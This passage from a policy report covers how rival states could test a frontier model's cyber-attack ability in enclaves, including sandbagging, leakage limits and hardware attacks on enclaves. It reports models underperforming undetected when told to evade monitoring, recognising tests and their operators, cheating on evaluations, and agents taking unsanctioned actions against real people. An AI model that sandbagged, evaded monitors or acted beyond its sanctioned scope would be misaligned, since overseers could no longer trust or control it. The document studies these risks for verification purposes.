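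AISI thinks the classifiers would have blocked much of this behaviour, so the figure would probably have been much lower with them on. Both figures would be true of the same weights. A business that buys access to the public model cares about the lower figure, but a state that fears the model's owner needs the higher one, because the owner's military would have no reason to leave the classifiers on.

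A commitment to the weights alone leaves this choice open. The answering state could submit the right weights, attach a classifier that blocks anything resembling an attack, and get a "no" that is accurate for the system tested. The two states need to commit to the weights, any additional programs that can block or change an answer, the instructions, the tools and the reasoning setting. In the hypothetical exchange, "safeguards off" must also mean that the model's trained refusals are off, which takes more than changing a setting.

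AISI's test measured what the model was inclined to do when nobody had asked for an attack. In the hypothetical exchange, testers explicitly ask for one, so the test measures ability. Inclination still affects the score, because a model that declines to try will fail.

Testing at full strength is also dangerous. According to OpenAI, in the incident that inspired those scenarios, AISI had switched off the classifiers on OpenAI's model to measure its underlying capability, and had given agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Two rival states could hardly risk an accident like that in the middle of an exchange, which is another reason to keep the range sealed inside the enclave and accept a slightly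 weaker test.

### When the model or its owner holds back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The owner can arrange it by submitting a model it has trained to do badly on certain kinds of task. A model might also underperform unprompted, to appear harmless when it detects a test. The cause matters little to the asking state, because the score is too low in both cases.

When researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade, and that in broader tests it broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring about use by OpenAI's customers, but much less so about a hostile owner, who can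 instruct or train the model to underperform.

The model could also easily work out that it was being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform, with some countermeasures in place. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model could recognise a range built by a foreign government as a test at least as easily, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra.

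The asking state may not be able to detect sandbagging reliably. In late 2025, AISI ran an auditing game with ten detection methods. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

Looking inside the model may help. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to recognise lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The biggest gain came from giving the detectors access to one hidden layer, while more queries or a larger detector added modest gains. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies absent from the training data, and a rival that wanted to deceive would presumably choose a new kind.

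Such a detector could run in the enclave and release only a warning flag. But it has to learn from examples of the tested model both lying and telling the truth, and the asking state would first have to collect these from a model it has never seen. It would be easier to skip detection and try to recover the missing performance directly.

### Letting the asking state train the model

The asking state could ask to fine-tune the model inside the enclave before the test, giving it a short extra round of training on examples of the task. In AISI's game, this was the only approach that consistently recovered the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration was enough. It also raised the scores of some models in which no ability had been hidden, so a higher score did not prove that anyone had cheated. The method still suits the asking state, which only needs to know what the model can do.

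Fine-tuning would also remove most of the trained refusals and give some idea of what the rival could achieve by training the model further. The asking state would have to use practice material that resembled the range without copying it. Otherwise the model might memorise the route, and a "yes" would be very weak evidence of its ability.

The cost depends on the method. Ordinary training keeps about 12 bytes in memory for every weight: the weight, the latest suggested change to it, and two running averages of past changes. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 12,000 gigabytes, or 150 H100s, against the 13 needed to hold the weights for a test at one byte each. A cheaper and widely used method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each table of weights *W* alone and adds a correction made from two thin tables:

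*W′* = *W* + *AB*.

If *W* is 10,000 by 10,000, it has 100 million entries, while *A* (10,000 by 16) and *B* (16 by 10,000) together have 320,000, about 0.3% as many. The enclave still has to hold the full model, but it needs to train and store very little beyond that. The method is probably good enough to undo refusals, but is less certain to teach the model a skill it lacks.

The answering state would object less to the expense than to letting a rival's code adjust its most valuable file, and it would want proof that the altered copy never left the enclave. It could also fairly complain that the question had changed, because a "yes" after fine-tuning describes a model that the asking state helped to make and that nobody may be using. As a compromise, the two sides could run the range twice, first on the model as submitted and then after a fixed amount of training agreed beforehand. If the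 model fails the first time and passes the second, the asking state learns that the ability was easy to bring out, whoever was to blame for the first failure.

The answering state could still undermine fine-tuning by preparing a model that resists further training. Failing a test after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence that a model lacks a capability than failing before it, but it isn't conclusive.

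### Can any test show that an ability is absent?

Some researchers doubt that tests of behaviour can ever support conclusions of this kind. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) surveys 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. It finds that they increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives or a limit on catastrophic capability, while outside evaluators mostly see only what a model writes and does. Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that a model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart.

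They consider testing sufficient to show that a capability is present, and often adequate to establish narrow limits on what a model can do. For other claims, they want evidence from inside the model, including detectors like the ones described above and comparisons of the model before and after its safety training. They want an independent verifier to reproduce all of this evidence in an enclave.

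One objection is that regulators certify aircraft and medical devices without this, based on tests and a documented argument that the product is safe. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas nobody understands frontier models comparably well. That seems right, and the comparison is even weaker for a rival state, which might set up its model to pass inspection.

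They think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model could be just as fragile. A detector may give the same reading every time while picking up something irrelevant. They propose requiring several independent lines of evidence to agree, and concede that if this fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. They also think the full version of their plan is infeasible for the largest models, partly because enclaves would slow them down too much. In measurements, models spread over eight GPUs lost only a few per cent of their speed in enclaves, which suggests that this is too pessimistic for running a model, though the analysis their plan calls for takes much more computation.

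Others argue that developers should assume the worst about a model and restrict what it can do, so that its hidden properties matter less. A company can do that with its own model, but the asking state doesn't control the rival's machines. The closest it can come is to defend its own networks as if the answer were "yes".

The argument about identical records is sound, but it assumes a fixed test. On the cyber question, an asking state that can raise the budget, switch off the classifiers and train the model can keep changing the conditions until a hidden ability shows up in the record, as it did in AISI's game. Hidden objectives are harder to expose, because nobody knows what to train the model to reveal.

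### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

A "yes" and a "no" are not equally informative, as an example shows. Suppose the asking state thinks there is an even chance that the rival's model can take over the network. Suppose also that a model without the ability would still get a "yes" 2% of the time, through luck or an unintended shortcut. The value of each answer then depends on how often a model with the ability would pass, which measures how well the test draws that ability out. Bayes' rule gives the following.

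| Chance that a capable model passes | Chance that the model is capable after a "yes" | Chance that the model is capable after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 9% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 10% | 83% | 48% |

A "yes" remains strong evidence in every row of the table because it is hard to fake. A weak model can't take over a network it has never seen. The main risk is cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, so the scoring rules must account for it.

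A "no" is less informative when the chance in the first column is lower. In the bottom row, roughly where a determined sandbagger would put the test, a "no" lowers the asking state's estimate only from 50% to 48%. More attempts reduce the effect of luck but won't fix this, because a model that holds back on the first attempt will also hold back on the fiftieth.

The wording of the answer should reflect this difference. A "yes" can be reported more or less as it is, but a "no" should be reported as "the submitted model completed the attack in fewer than three of ten attempts", along with the tools, the budget and the amount of training by the asking state. A defence ministry could reasonably use that result to decide what to test next, but it would be foolish to cut spending on network security because of it.

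## Limiting what the answers give away

Even if the enclave leaks nothing, the fingerprints match and the model performs as well as it can, the answer still reveals something about the secret model. Encryption can't prevent this, because the asking state has to be able to read the answer.

Duddu and He measured how much a model can reveal this way. They put three small open-weight language models in an enclave with one party's private document and let other parties ask questions about it. Ordinary questions drew out almost none of the sensitive details. When attackers designed questions to extract those details, two of the models repeated them in every answer and the third did so in 57% of answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check and rewrite the answers, which cut leakage to 5% or less in all their tests. The two states could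 filter the cyber model's writing in the same way, but releasing none of it would be safer.

### Four ways to report the same test

The ten attempts in the hypothetical exchange could produce a short report or a very long one. The information in a report is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A report with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits.

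| Report | Possible values | Maximum information | What the asking state learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | Whether the model reached the pass mark |
| Exact number of successes | 11 (0 to 10) | 3.5 bits | Roughly how reliable the attack is |
| Steps completed in each attempt | 33¹⁰ | 50 bits | Where the model tends to get stuck |
| Full transcripts | Practically unlimited | Billions of bits | How the model attacks |

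A yes-or-no answer often reveals less than one bit of information. If the state asking the question is already 98% sure the answer is "yes", it gains only about 0.14 bits on average from the result.

Adding the exact number of successes to the answer would help the asking state, because a model that succeeds ten times out of ten is a more urgent threat than one that succeeds three times. But it would also reveal how fast the answering state's models are improving, which a pass-or-fail report can hide. If one version succeeded three times and the next succeeded six times, a pass-or-fail report would be "yes" both times.

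Reporting which steps the model completed would expose its weaknesses. If most attempts stalled at the same step, the asking state could work out which defence had stopped the model and install it on all its networks.

Transcripts reveal far more. The model can use up to a billion tokens over the ten attempts. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the upper limit is about 17 billion bits. Real text is predictable and carries much less, but a working attack program may need only a few thousand characters. A realistic range runs real commercial software, and the model might break in through a flaw that nobody else has found. The transcript would then show the rival how to exploit that flaw and how to protect itself against it. The rival could also train its own model on the transcripts.

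Removing the sensitive parts would not work well either. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a brain or body scan, where it is very hard to remove personal information without spoiling the scan for cancer researchers. A hacking transcript has the same problem, because the steps that prove the model broke in are the ones the answering state wants to hide.

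Adding even a little to a short answer can reveal more of a secret. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) tested nine models that choose from a fixed list and can return other fields, such as confidence scores, with their choice. Releasing the full output instead of only the choice made it 11 to 24 percentage points easier to recover a secret. The full output was more useful to the recipient in every comparison, but the confidence scores increased leakage without consistently helping. The cases were synthetic, and the program trying to recover each secret already knew the two possible answers, so the size of the effect may be different in a real exchange. The two states should still have to justify every extra field.

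### How small answers add up

Suppose the asking state has twenty tests of rising difficulty, and a model that passes one test also passes all the easier ones. The model's level is the number of tests it passes, from 0 to 20, which makes 21 possibilities. Each well-chosen question roughly halves them. For a model at level 13, the questions could go like this:

| Question | Answer | Levels still possible |
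|---|---|---|
| Does it pass test 10? | Yes | 10 to 20 |
| Does it pass test 15? | No | 10 to 14 |
| Does it pass test 12? | Yes | 12 to 14 |
| Does it pass test 13? | Yes | 13 or 14 |
| Does it pass test 14? | No | 13 |

An answering state that refused to publish a model's score but kept agreeing to answer one more pass-or-fail question would have revealed the exact score by the fifth answer, whatever it was. In practice, the asking state might have to repeat some questions, because chance can affect results near the pass mark.

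Changing the pass mark has the same effect. The asking state could find the exact number of successes in ten attempts with at most four questions, by asking whether the model succeeded at least six times, then at least three or at least nine depending on the answer, and so on.

The asking state can also compare the answers from two tests that differ in one detail, much as OpenMined's survey-taker works out one student's age from two averages. It could run the same range twice, fixing one software flaw in between. If the model passes the first time and clearly fails the second, it probably relied on that flaw, which neither answer would reveal alone.

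### A budget fixed in advance

The answering state can limit what its answers give away by agreeing beforehand how many questions it will answer in total. A question repeated with a new pass mark or a slightly altered range has to count as a new question. Answers in the hypothetical exchange expire after three months, so a total of five questions would last a little over a year if the asking state repeated the same question each time the answer expired. The two states would have to negotiate the total and how to enforce it.

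It also helps to fix the questions in advance. If the asking state has to name its five tests before it hears any answers, it learns only how many the model passes. The six possible results divide the 21 levels into bands of three or four, so the asking state gets at most 2.6 bits instead of 4.4. However, it can't follow up on a surprising answer.

Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, built a working leakage budget for a different purpose. A small model on a user's device reads a private document, and a larger model in the cloud helps to write the answer without seeing the document. In the usual design, the small model sends draft wording to the cloud for checking. When Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in the document, the code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in drafts that the cloud rejected. Their system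 sends the cloud only the text of the answer. A "leakage ledger" on the device measures how far the private document has shifted each token from what the cloud's own predictions would have produced, and counts that shift against the budget. Once the budget runs out, the document stops influencing the answer.

Limiting leakage made the system less useful. On maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud, an unlimited leakage budget raised a small model's accuracy from 41% to 83%. The ledger records leakage in nats (about 1.44 bits each), and the solutions used 52 to 72 nats on average. With a budget of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud achieved without the numbers.

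Because the ledger limits only the average leak, a secret can still leak in full some of the time. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, so a system that revealed the whole code 29% of the time and nothing otherwise would leak about 4 nats on average. Under the ledger's guarantee, a budget of 4 nats allows up to a 34% chance that the cloud guesses the code. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes the general point that average measures suit channels that people use many times, but fit poorly when an adversary sees only one output or a few.

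The two states can get a firmer limit by counting the possible answers. Five yes-or-no answers can form at most 32 different sequences, so they can multiply the chance of guessing a secret by at most 32. For the six-digit code, the chance rises from one in a million to at most 32 in a million. The 4-nat budget equals 5.8 bits, only slightly more than the five bits these answers can carry, but it allows a far worse outcome.

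People who share results can also combine their budgets. In OpenMined's example, ten researchers with separate budgets for the same medical records could together use all ten. OpenMined recommends a single shared budget if the researchers might cooperate. A state that gave five answers to each of three allied governments should assume that each of them has all fifteen.

Answers can also reveal more when combined with information from outside the exchange. Netflix once released film ratings without the users' names, and researchers identified some of the users by matching the ratings with ones posted publicly on IMDb, a film website. The answering state would have to guess what its rival's spies already know and what they could work out by adding the answers to it.

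### Adding noise to the answer

Differential privacy protects secrets by adding random noise to answers and measuring how much protection the noise gives. Suppose *A* is the procedure that produces an answer, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two possible values of the secret, and *R* is any set of answers. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) states the condition for its strict, "local" form as

P(*A*(*x*₁) ∈ *R*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*x*₂) ∈ *R*).

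The privacy setting ε (epsilon) limits how much an answer can reveal about the secret. At zero, each answer is as likely under one value of the secret as under any other, so it reveals nothing. At 1, an answer can be up to e (about 2.7) times as likely under one value as under another.

Randomised response is the simplest way to meet this condition for a yes-or-no question, and it suits surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person gives the true answer with probability *p* and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely from someone whose true answer is "yes" as from someone whose true answer is "no". Setting that ratio equal to e^ε gives

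*p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At a privacy setting of 1, *p* is 2.718/3.718, so people give the true answer about 73% of the time.

This works well for a large group. If 20% of 10,000 people have done something embarrassing, about 36% will say "yes". A researcher who knows *p* can work back from 36% to 20%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, though nobody can tell whether any particular "yes" was true.

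The asking state is asking about only one model. In the previous section's most favourable case, it was 98% sure that the rival's model had the ability after a "yes" and 9% sure after a "no". With randomised response at a setting of 1, those figures become 71% and 30%. A defence ministry would struggle to act on either, and the answering state could dismiss an unwelcome "yes" as noise.

The difficulty comes from the purpose of differential privacy, which NIST (2025) describes as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Near, Darais and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, expect a private analysis to reveal useful information about the population. In the cyber test, the asking state wants the fact about the individual, so any noise that protects that fact also ruins the answer.

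Adding noise to the answers would suit some of the asking state's other questions. If the answering state reported what share of 1,000 harmful requests its model refused, noise equivalent to a few requests would barely change the share but would help hide whether the model had refused any particular request. Noise would be less helpful in a search for stolen plans in the training data, because noise that could hide any single document could also hide the plans.

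Repeating a question weakens the protection further. If the enclave drew fresh noise each time, the asking state could ask the same question eleven times and take the majority answer, which would be right 95% of the time. *RAPPOR* (2014), a system for collecting data from users repeatedly, deals with this by generating a noisy answer once, storing it and reusing it in place of the true one. The two states would need the same rule, and it would have to cover trivial variations of a question. Otherwise, the asking state could change one file in the range and get a fresh answer.

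Storing the answer protects the secret fully only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. A model's abilities change, but the changes are correlated, because a new version can nearly always do what the old one could. If the states repeated the question every three months with fresh noise, an asking state that started with even odds and received four "yes" answers in a year would be 98% sure that the true answer was "yes".

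### Whether bits measure harm

The best reason to cap the number of bits the answers reveal is that the cap limits what a rival can reconstruct, whatever its intentions or computing power. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, contain about 8 trillion bits, and nobody can rebuild them from five yes-or-no answers, which reveal at most five bits. With a cap, the answering state also doesn't have to foresee every use a rival might make of an answer.

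Researchers have extended this reasoning beyond guessing a secret. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) uses "gain functions", which measure how much each guess is worth to an attacker. For example, one gain function describes an attacker who has several tries at a password. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites the "miracle" theorem, which shows that the worst-case leakage for an attacker with one guess at the secret is also an upper limit on the leakage for any gain function. A single yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double the attacker's expected gain.

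That is less reassuring than it sounds, because twice a large gain is a lot, and the theorem assumes that gains are never negative, whereas states can lose. Suppose the asking state is considering a cyberattack that would gain it 100 if the rival's model is weak and lose it 100 to retaliation if the model is strong. At even odds, the expected gain from attacking is zero. With a truthful answer, the state would attack only when the model is weak, and its expected gain would rise to 50. That one bit would make an attack worthwhile, while a thousand bits about how the model formats its commands would not affect the decision.

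Some valuable secrets are very short. If one of a program's million functions contains a flaw, about 20 bits are enough to identify that function.

A bit budget therefore protects well against theft of the weights and methods, but is a poor guide to whether the answering state should agree to a particular question. Before agreeing, the state should consider what its rival would do after a "yes" and after a "no". If either reaction would be intolerable, the question is too dangerous, even though the answer reveals only one bit.

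### What the test reveals about the asking state

The answering state also learns about the asking state. It helps to draft the question, so even if it never sees the range, it knows that the asking state is worried about attacks on company networks. A request for a range with industrial control equipment would suggest a worry about power or water supplies. The pass mark shows how much risk the asking state will tolerate, and in a series of questions, the choice of the next test shows how the asking state interpreted the last answer. The mock range that the states use for debugging reveals what kinds of commands the real one accepts. If the answering state saw the transcripts, it would learn the techniques that the range's builders know, because they had to plan at least one route through the range.

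The final answer can also give something away. If the range copies the asking state's own networks, the answering state would learn from a "yes" that its model could probably break into them. The asking state would therefore want the result sent only to itself, which is an option in *Double Blind Evals*. The answering state could accept this if it knew exactly what form the answer would take.

The asking state could hide its real concern among decoys. For example, it could build ranges for a bank, a hospital, an electricity company and a port, and secretly mark the one it cares about before the test. The enclave would run the model on all four, but the program would release only the answer for the marked range. The answering state would reveal one bit without learning which range it was about. At $85 per attempt and ten attempts per range, running all four would cost about $3,400 instead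 of $850, and building the three extra ranges would cost far more than that.

Duddu and He used the same idea to hide which records in a private database are relevant to a question. If a program reads only the relevant records, an observer can often tell what the question was about. Their program reads every record in the same order each time, which cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. However, the reading time grows in proportion to the size of the database.

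### Run time and message size

How long an answer takes to arrive can also leak information. Yuan and colleagues' guarantee covers only the content of messages, not their timing. Duddu and He point out that a language model takes longer to write more tokens, so anyone who can time it can estimate the length of a hidden reply.

In the cyber test, a successful attempt would end when the model took over the last machine, whereas a failed attempt might continue until the tokens ran out. Whoever operates the computer running the enclave could learn the exact number of successes by counting the attempts that stopped early, even if the enclave encrypted the answer and released only a "yes" or "no". The time each successful attempt took would also show how easily the model succeeded.

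Duddu and He propose making the model produce a fixed number of tokens every time. The model adds padding after its real answer, and the program later removes it. The two states could likewise run every attempt to the full 100 million tokens, whatever the outcome. The $850 estimate for ten attempts is already based on full budgets, so this would add little to the cost of the test.

Every answer should also have the same length. Many kinds of encryption preserve the length of a message, so an encrypted "yes" would be one character longer than an encrypted "no". Failures count as answers too, so if the test can also end in "void" because of too many interruptions, it has three possible results and can reveal up to 1.6 bits.

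A dishonest asking state could deliberately leak secrets through timing, by having its hidden scoring code read part of the model's secrets and then wait a chosen number of seconds before finishing. A delay of up to an hour has 3,600 possible values, so it can carry nearly 12 bits per test, compared with one bit for the official answer. The program should hold every answer until an agreed time so that nobody outside can see the delay.

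A fixed schedule doesn't hide everything from someone close enough to measure the machine's power use, which changes with the work its chips are doing. Padding with meaningless tokens therefore helps only if producing them draws the same power as attacking a network.

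## Trusting the hardware when one rival controls it

The ten attempts in the hypothetical exchange run inside a secure enclave. If one of the two states houses the computer that contains the enclave, its engineers can examine the hardware for as long as they like, and they have a strong incentive to break in. They can measure the computer's power use and open its case.

### The assumption that the operator and the chip maker don't collude

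An enclave makes cheating difficult but not impossible. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the company that operates the computer and the company that made the chip would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. Users who think the two companies have too little to gain from colluding can therefore rely on the enclave.

Collusion between the chip maker and the operator would defeat every check that the users make. Besides the keys inside its chips, the maker could certify a key that it had given the operator as an ordinary file. The operator could then use that key to sign a report claiming that an enclave was running the agreed program. The signature would trace back to the maker, the nonce would be fresh and the hashes would match, but there would be no enclave. The two states would upload the weights and the test to a machine whose operator could read both.

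The assumption is reasonable when the two parties are a company and an auditor. In the Gemini pilot, Google ran the cloud, and Intel and NVIDIA made the chips. Intel had almost nothing to gain from helping Google read AVERI's prompts. It sells enclaves to customers who want protection from cloud companies, and a single proven case of collusion could ruin that business.

A government, however, can order a company in its jurisdiction to help and forbid it to tell anyone. That help could give the government a copy of a rival's best model or a look at the rival's attack tools, which a state would value far more than a chip maker's reputation. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so if one of the two states were the United States, the other would have to assume that all three might work for its rival.

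The states could try splitting the roles by housing the machine in one state and using chips from a company in the other. The operator and the maker would then be on opposite sides and would be unlikely to conspire. But each could still cheat alone. The maker's government might have had a weakness built into the chip, and the operator could physically tamper with the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclave technology, explains that users have to trust both AMD and whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically.

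### What the published attacks broke

Researchers have shown that a physical attack costs little. Three of the four attacks in the table use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The details of Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where its developers work. The details of TEE.fail come from SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, and those of Fabricked from Tom's Hardware. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe the newest of the four in *DDRop*.

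| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Protected data on servers with an older type of memory | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Secret keys of current Intel and AMD enclaves, and through them NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Physical access | Under $1,000 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Protected memory and attestation on AMD servers | Control of the host's software, no physical access | None |
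| DDRop, September 2026 | Protected memory and attestation on Intel servers, with a more limited effect on AMD's | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 |

The $159 figure excludes research and assembly and is based on the attacker building ten devices. It is still far less than the tens of millions of dollars that Bucknall and colleagues gave as the cost of training a leading model.

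DDRop works because the memory encryption in these enclaves hides data but doesn't check that it is up to date. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare it to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers, whose owner can't tell if the latest entry is missing. Chip makers left out this check so that enclaves could handle large workloads. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a different feature of the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. Changing that would also require new hardware inside the processor.

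In the hypothetical exchange, these weaknesses would help whichever state housed the machine. If the answering state housed it, that state could use DDRop on an Intel server to run its own program and make it pass attestation as the agreed one. The program could copy the range and then report "no". If the asking state housed the machine, it could read the model owner's protected files from memory while attestation still looked normal. NVIDIA's GPUs would not prevent this, because they rely on the enclave in the neighbouring processor to attest the whole set-up.

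Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings. After TEE.fail, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fixes, since its enclaves don't cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel had earlier pointed users to an optional mode that checks memory integrity and gives some added protection, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge attestation even with that mode on. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that a simple software patch is not feasible.

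AMD has sometimes done more than its policy requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a physical attack that the company still considers out of scope. AMD also acknowledged Fabricked, which needs no physical access, and issued firmware updates for it. But neither company claims that its enclaves can withstand a hostile host with physical access, which is the protection the two states need.

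*TEE Anchor* rightly points out that all the interposer attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so a well-guarded data centre resists them better. This should reassure a bank that rents a cloud server, because the guards keep strangers out. In the exchange, however, the guards would work for the rival, so they would not stop it from installing a device itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access by a government among the ways an attacker could reach the machine, along with rogue technicians and devices planted during delivery.

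The published attacks probably understate the danger. University teams carried them out and then told the manufacturers. An intelligence service that found a better attack would keep it secret.

### What an audit of WhatsApp's enclaves found

A host may be able to get past an enclave's protections without touching the hardware if the software around the enclave has gaps. Meta built a system that processes WhatsApp messages in enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so that it could offer AI features such as message summaries without being able to read the messages. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, according to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

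Several of the flaws could have let attestation succeed on a compromised machine. The system loaded some settings after measuring its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load spying code without changing the measurement. The measurement also left out the tables that tell an operating system which devices the machine has, so a hostile host could have added a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta now checks the settings strictly, and a custom start-up program verifies the tables.

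Two other flaws concerned the attestation report. The system relied on the processor's own firmware to report whether the processor had AMD's latest security fixes, but old, compromised firmware can report this falsely. Meta switched to a certificate that AMD signs. The report also contained no timestamp or random number from the user, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave once could have kept its report and used it to impersonate a genuine server indefinitely. Each report now includes a random number from the user's connection.

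Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly before launch. It left eight minor ones open and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the enclave idea was sound and that the gaps came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, but it expected other teams to make the same mistakes. It also noted that Meta had to restrict which processors the system would accept, because AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks.

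The audit missed an important weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research on it led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A user can verify a genuine enclave and then end up sending data to a different, hostile machine, because attestation shows which software is running but not where. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped the diversion. WhatsApp's system was among those affected. Two states therefore can't rely on inspecting and guarding one machine if the files travel to it over a network. Their engineers should carry the encrypted files to the site and load them there.

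Meta and its auditors both wanted to close the gaps, but an engineer from either the asking or the answering state who found a flaw in the enclave's software would be tempted to say nothing and use it. Neither state can rely on the other to report flaws, so each has to do its own full review. A reviewer from a third country might help, but that reviewer's government might want to use the flaw too.

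### Ways to rely less on the host and the chip maker

No remedy deals with both the host and the maker at a reasonable speed, so the two states would have to combine several.

| Remedy | What it guards against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint custody at a neutral site | Physical attacks by a single host | Weaknesses built into the chips | Guards, and a site both accept |
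| Random selection and inspection | Doctored individual chips | A weakness in every chip | Ruined chips, unsolved inspection problems |
| Two machines of different origin | A forged answer | A leak from either machine | Twice the hardware and code review |
| Simple, purpose-built hardware | Hidden functions in complex chips | Errors by the AI chips it supervises | Years of development |
| Cryptography without a trusted chip | Attacks on the other side's hardware | Most of the cyber test, which is too large | Extreme slowness |

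Joint custody probably gives the most protection for the least money, because it removes the private access that interposer attacks need. Engineers from both states would install the machine in a sealed room, watch it until the test ended and then jointly destroy its memory and processors. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Allowing for holidays, five guards from each state could keep the room under constant joint watch.

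Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the projects states would have to start early, and Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to build small, jointly secured clusters and tamper-proof server enclosures. Those proposals are for checking large amounts of training. The cyber test could run on as few as two servers, so it would need only one room. The country hosting it would hold neither secret, unlike the neutral inspectorate, which runs into the recursive oversight problem. The host would still attract spies from both sides, and the answering state would have to let an encrypted copy of its weights leave its territory.

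Joint custody begins when the machine arrives, so it doesn't protect against anything that happened to the chips earlier. The states could deal with some of that by buying more chips than they need. Suppose they buy 100 identical GPUs, draw 16 at random for the two servers and have inspectors take the other 84 apart. If one state had secretly replaced a single GPU with a doctored one, it would escape detection only if the draw happened to pick that GPU, a chance of 16%. If it needed three doctored GPUs in the machine, the chance that all three would end up there would be

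(16/100) × (15/99) × (14/98) ≈ 0.35%.

Buying 1,000 GPUs instead of 100 would cut the chance for a single doctored GPU to 1.6%. GPUs cost roughly $30,000 each, so taking apart 84 would cost about $2.5 million.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a doctored chip when they examine it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Inspectors would need to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the design, which the maker would have to show them. Random selection also doesn't protect against a weakness that every chip shares, such as the one in memory encryption that DDRop exploits.

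If the states can't agree on one maker, they can use two. The United States and China, for example, both have companies that design AI chips, so each could supply a machine, and the result would count only if the two machines agreed. Suppose each machine has a 10% chance of being secretly under one state's control, independently of the other. Forging the answer would require controlling both machines, which has a 1% chance. But stealing a secret would require controlling only one, and the chance of that rises from 10% with one machine to 19% with two, because both would hold the weights and the range.

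Honest machines might also disagree. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a ten-attempt test gives a "yes" about 62% of the time, so two separate tests would disagree about 47% of the time. Using the same random choices on both machines wouldn't fully solve this, because different chips round numbers differently. It would be better to run the attempts on one machine and have the other recompute randomly chosen parts of the transcript, allowing for small rounding differences.

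Another approach leaves the fast AI chips as they are and adds a small purpose-built device, which both states understand, to control everything that goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, for example in an enclosure that destroys the chip when it senses tampering. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods in their report to need years of research first. Baker and colleagues also want open, thoroughly vetted designs for the security features inside AI chips, but chip makers would have to adopt them in their leading products.

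Manufacturers are moving slowly in this direction. In late 2026, AMD announced chips with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting after tampering. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples will not arrive before the second half of 2027, and AMD warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The chips are meant for uses such as defence systems and industrial equipment, and can't replace the GPUs that a frontier model needs.

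Secure multi-party computation is far too slow for the attempts, but it could handle the final comparison of two scores, with each state running its part of the computation on a computer it built itself. A zero-knowledge proof could support the enclave's answer.

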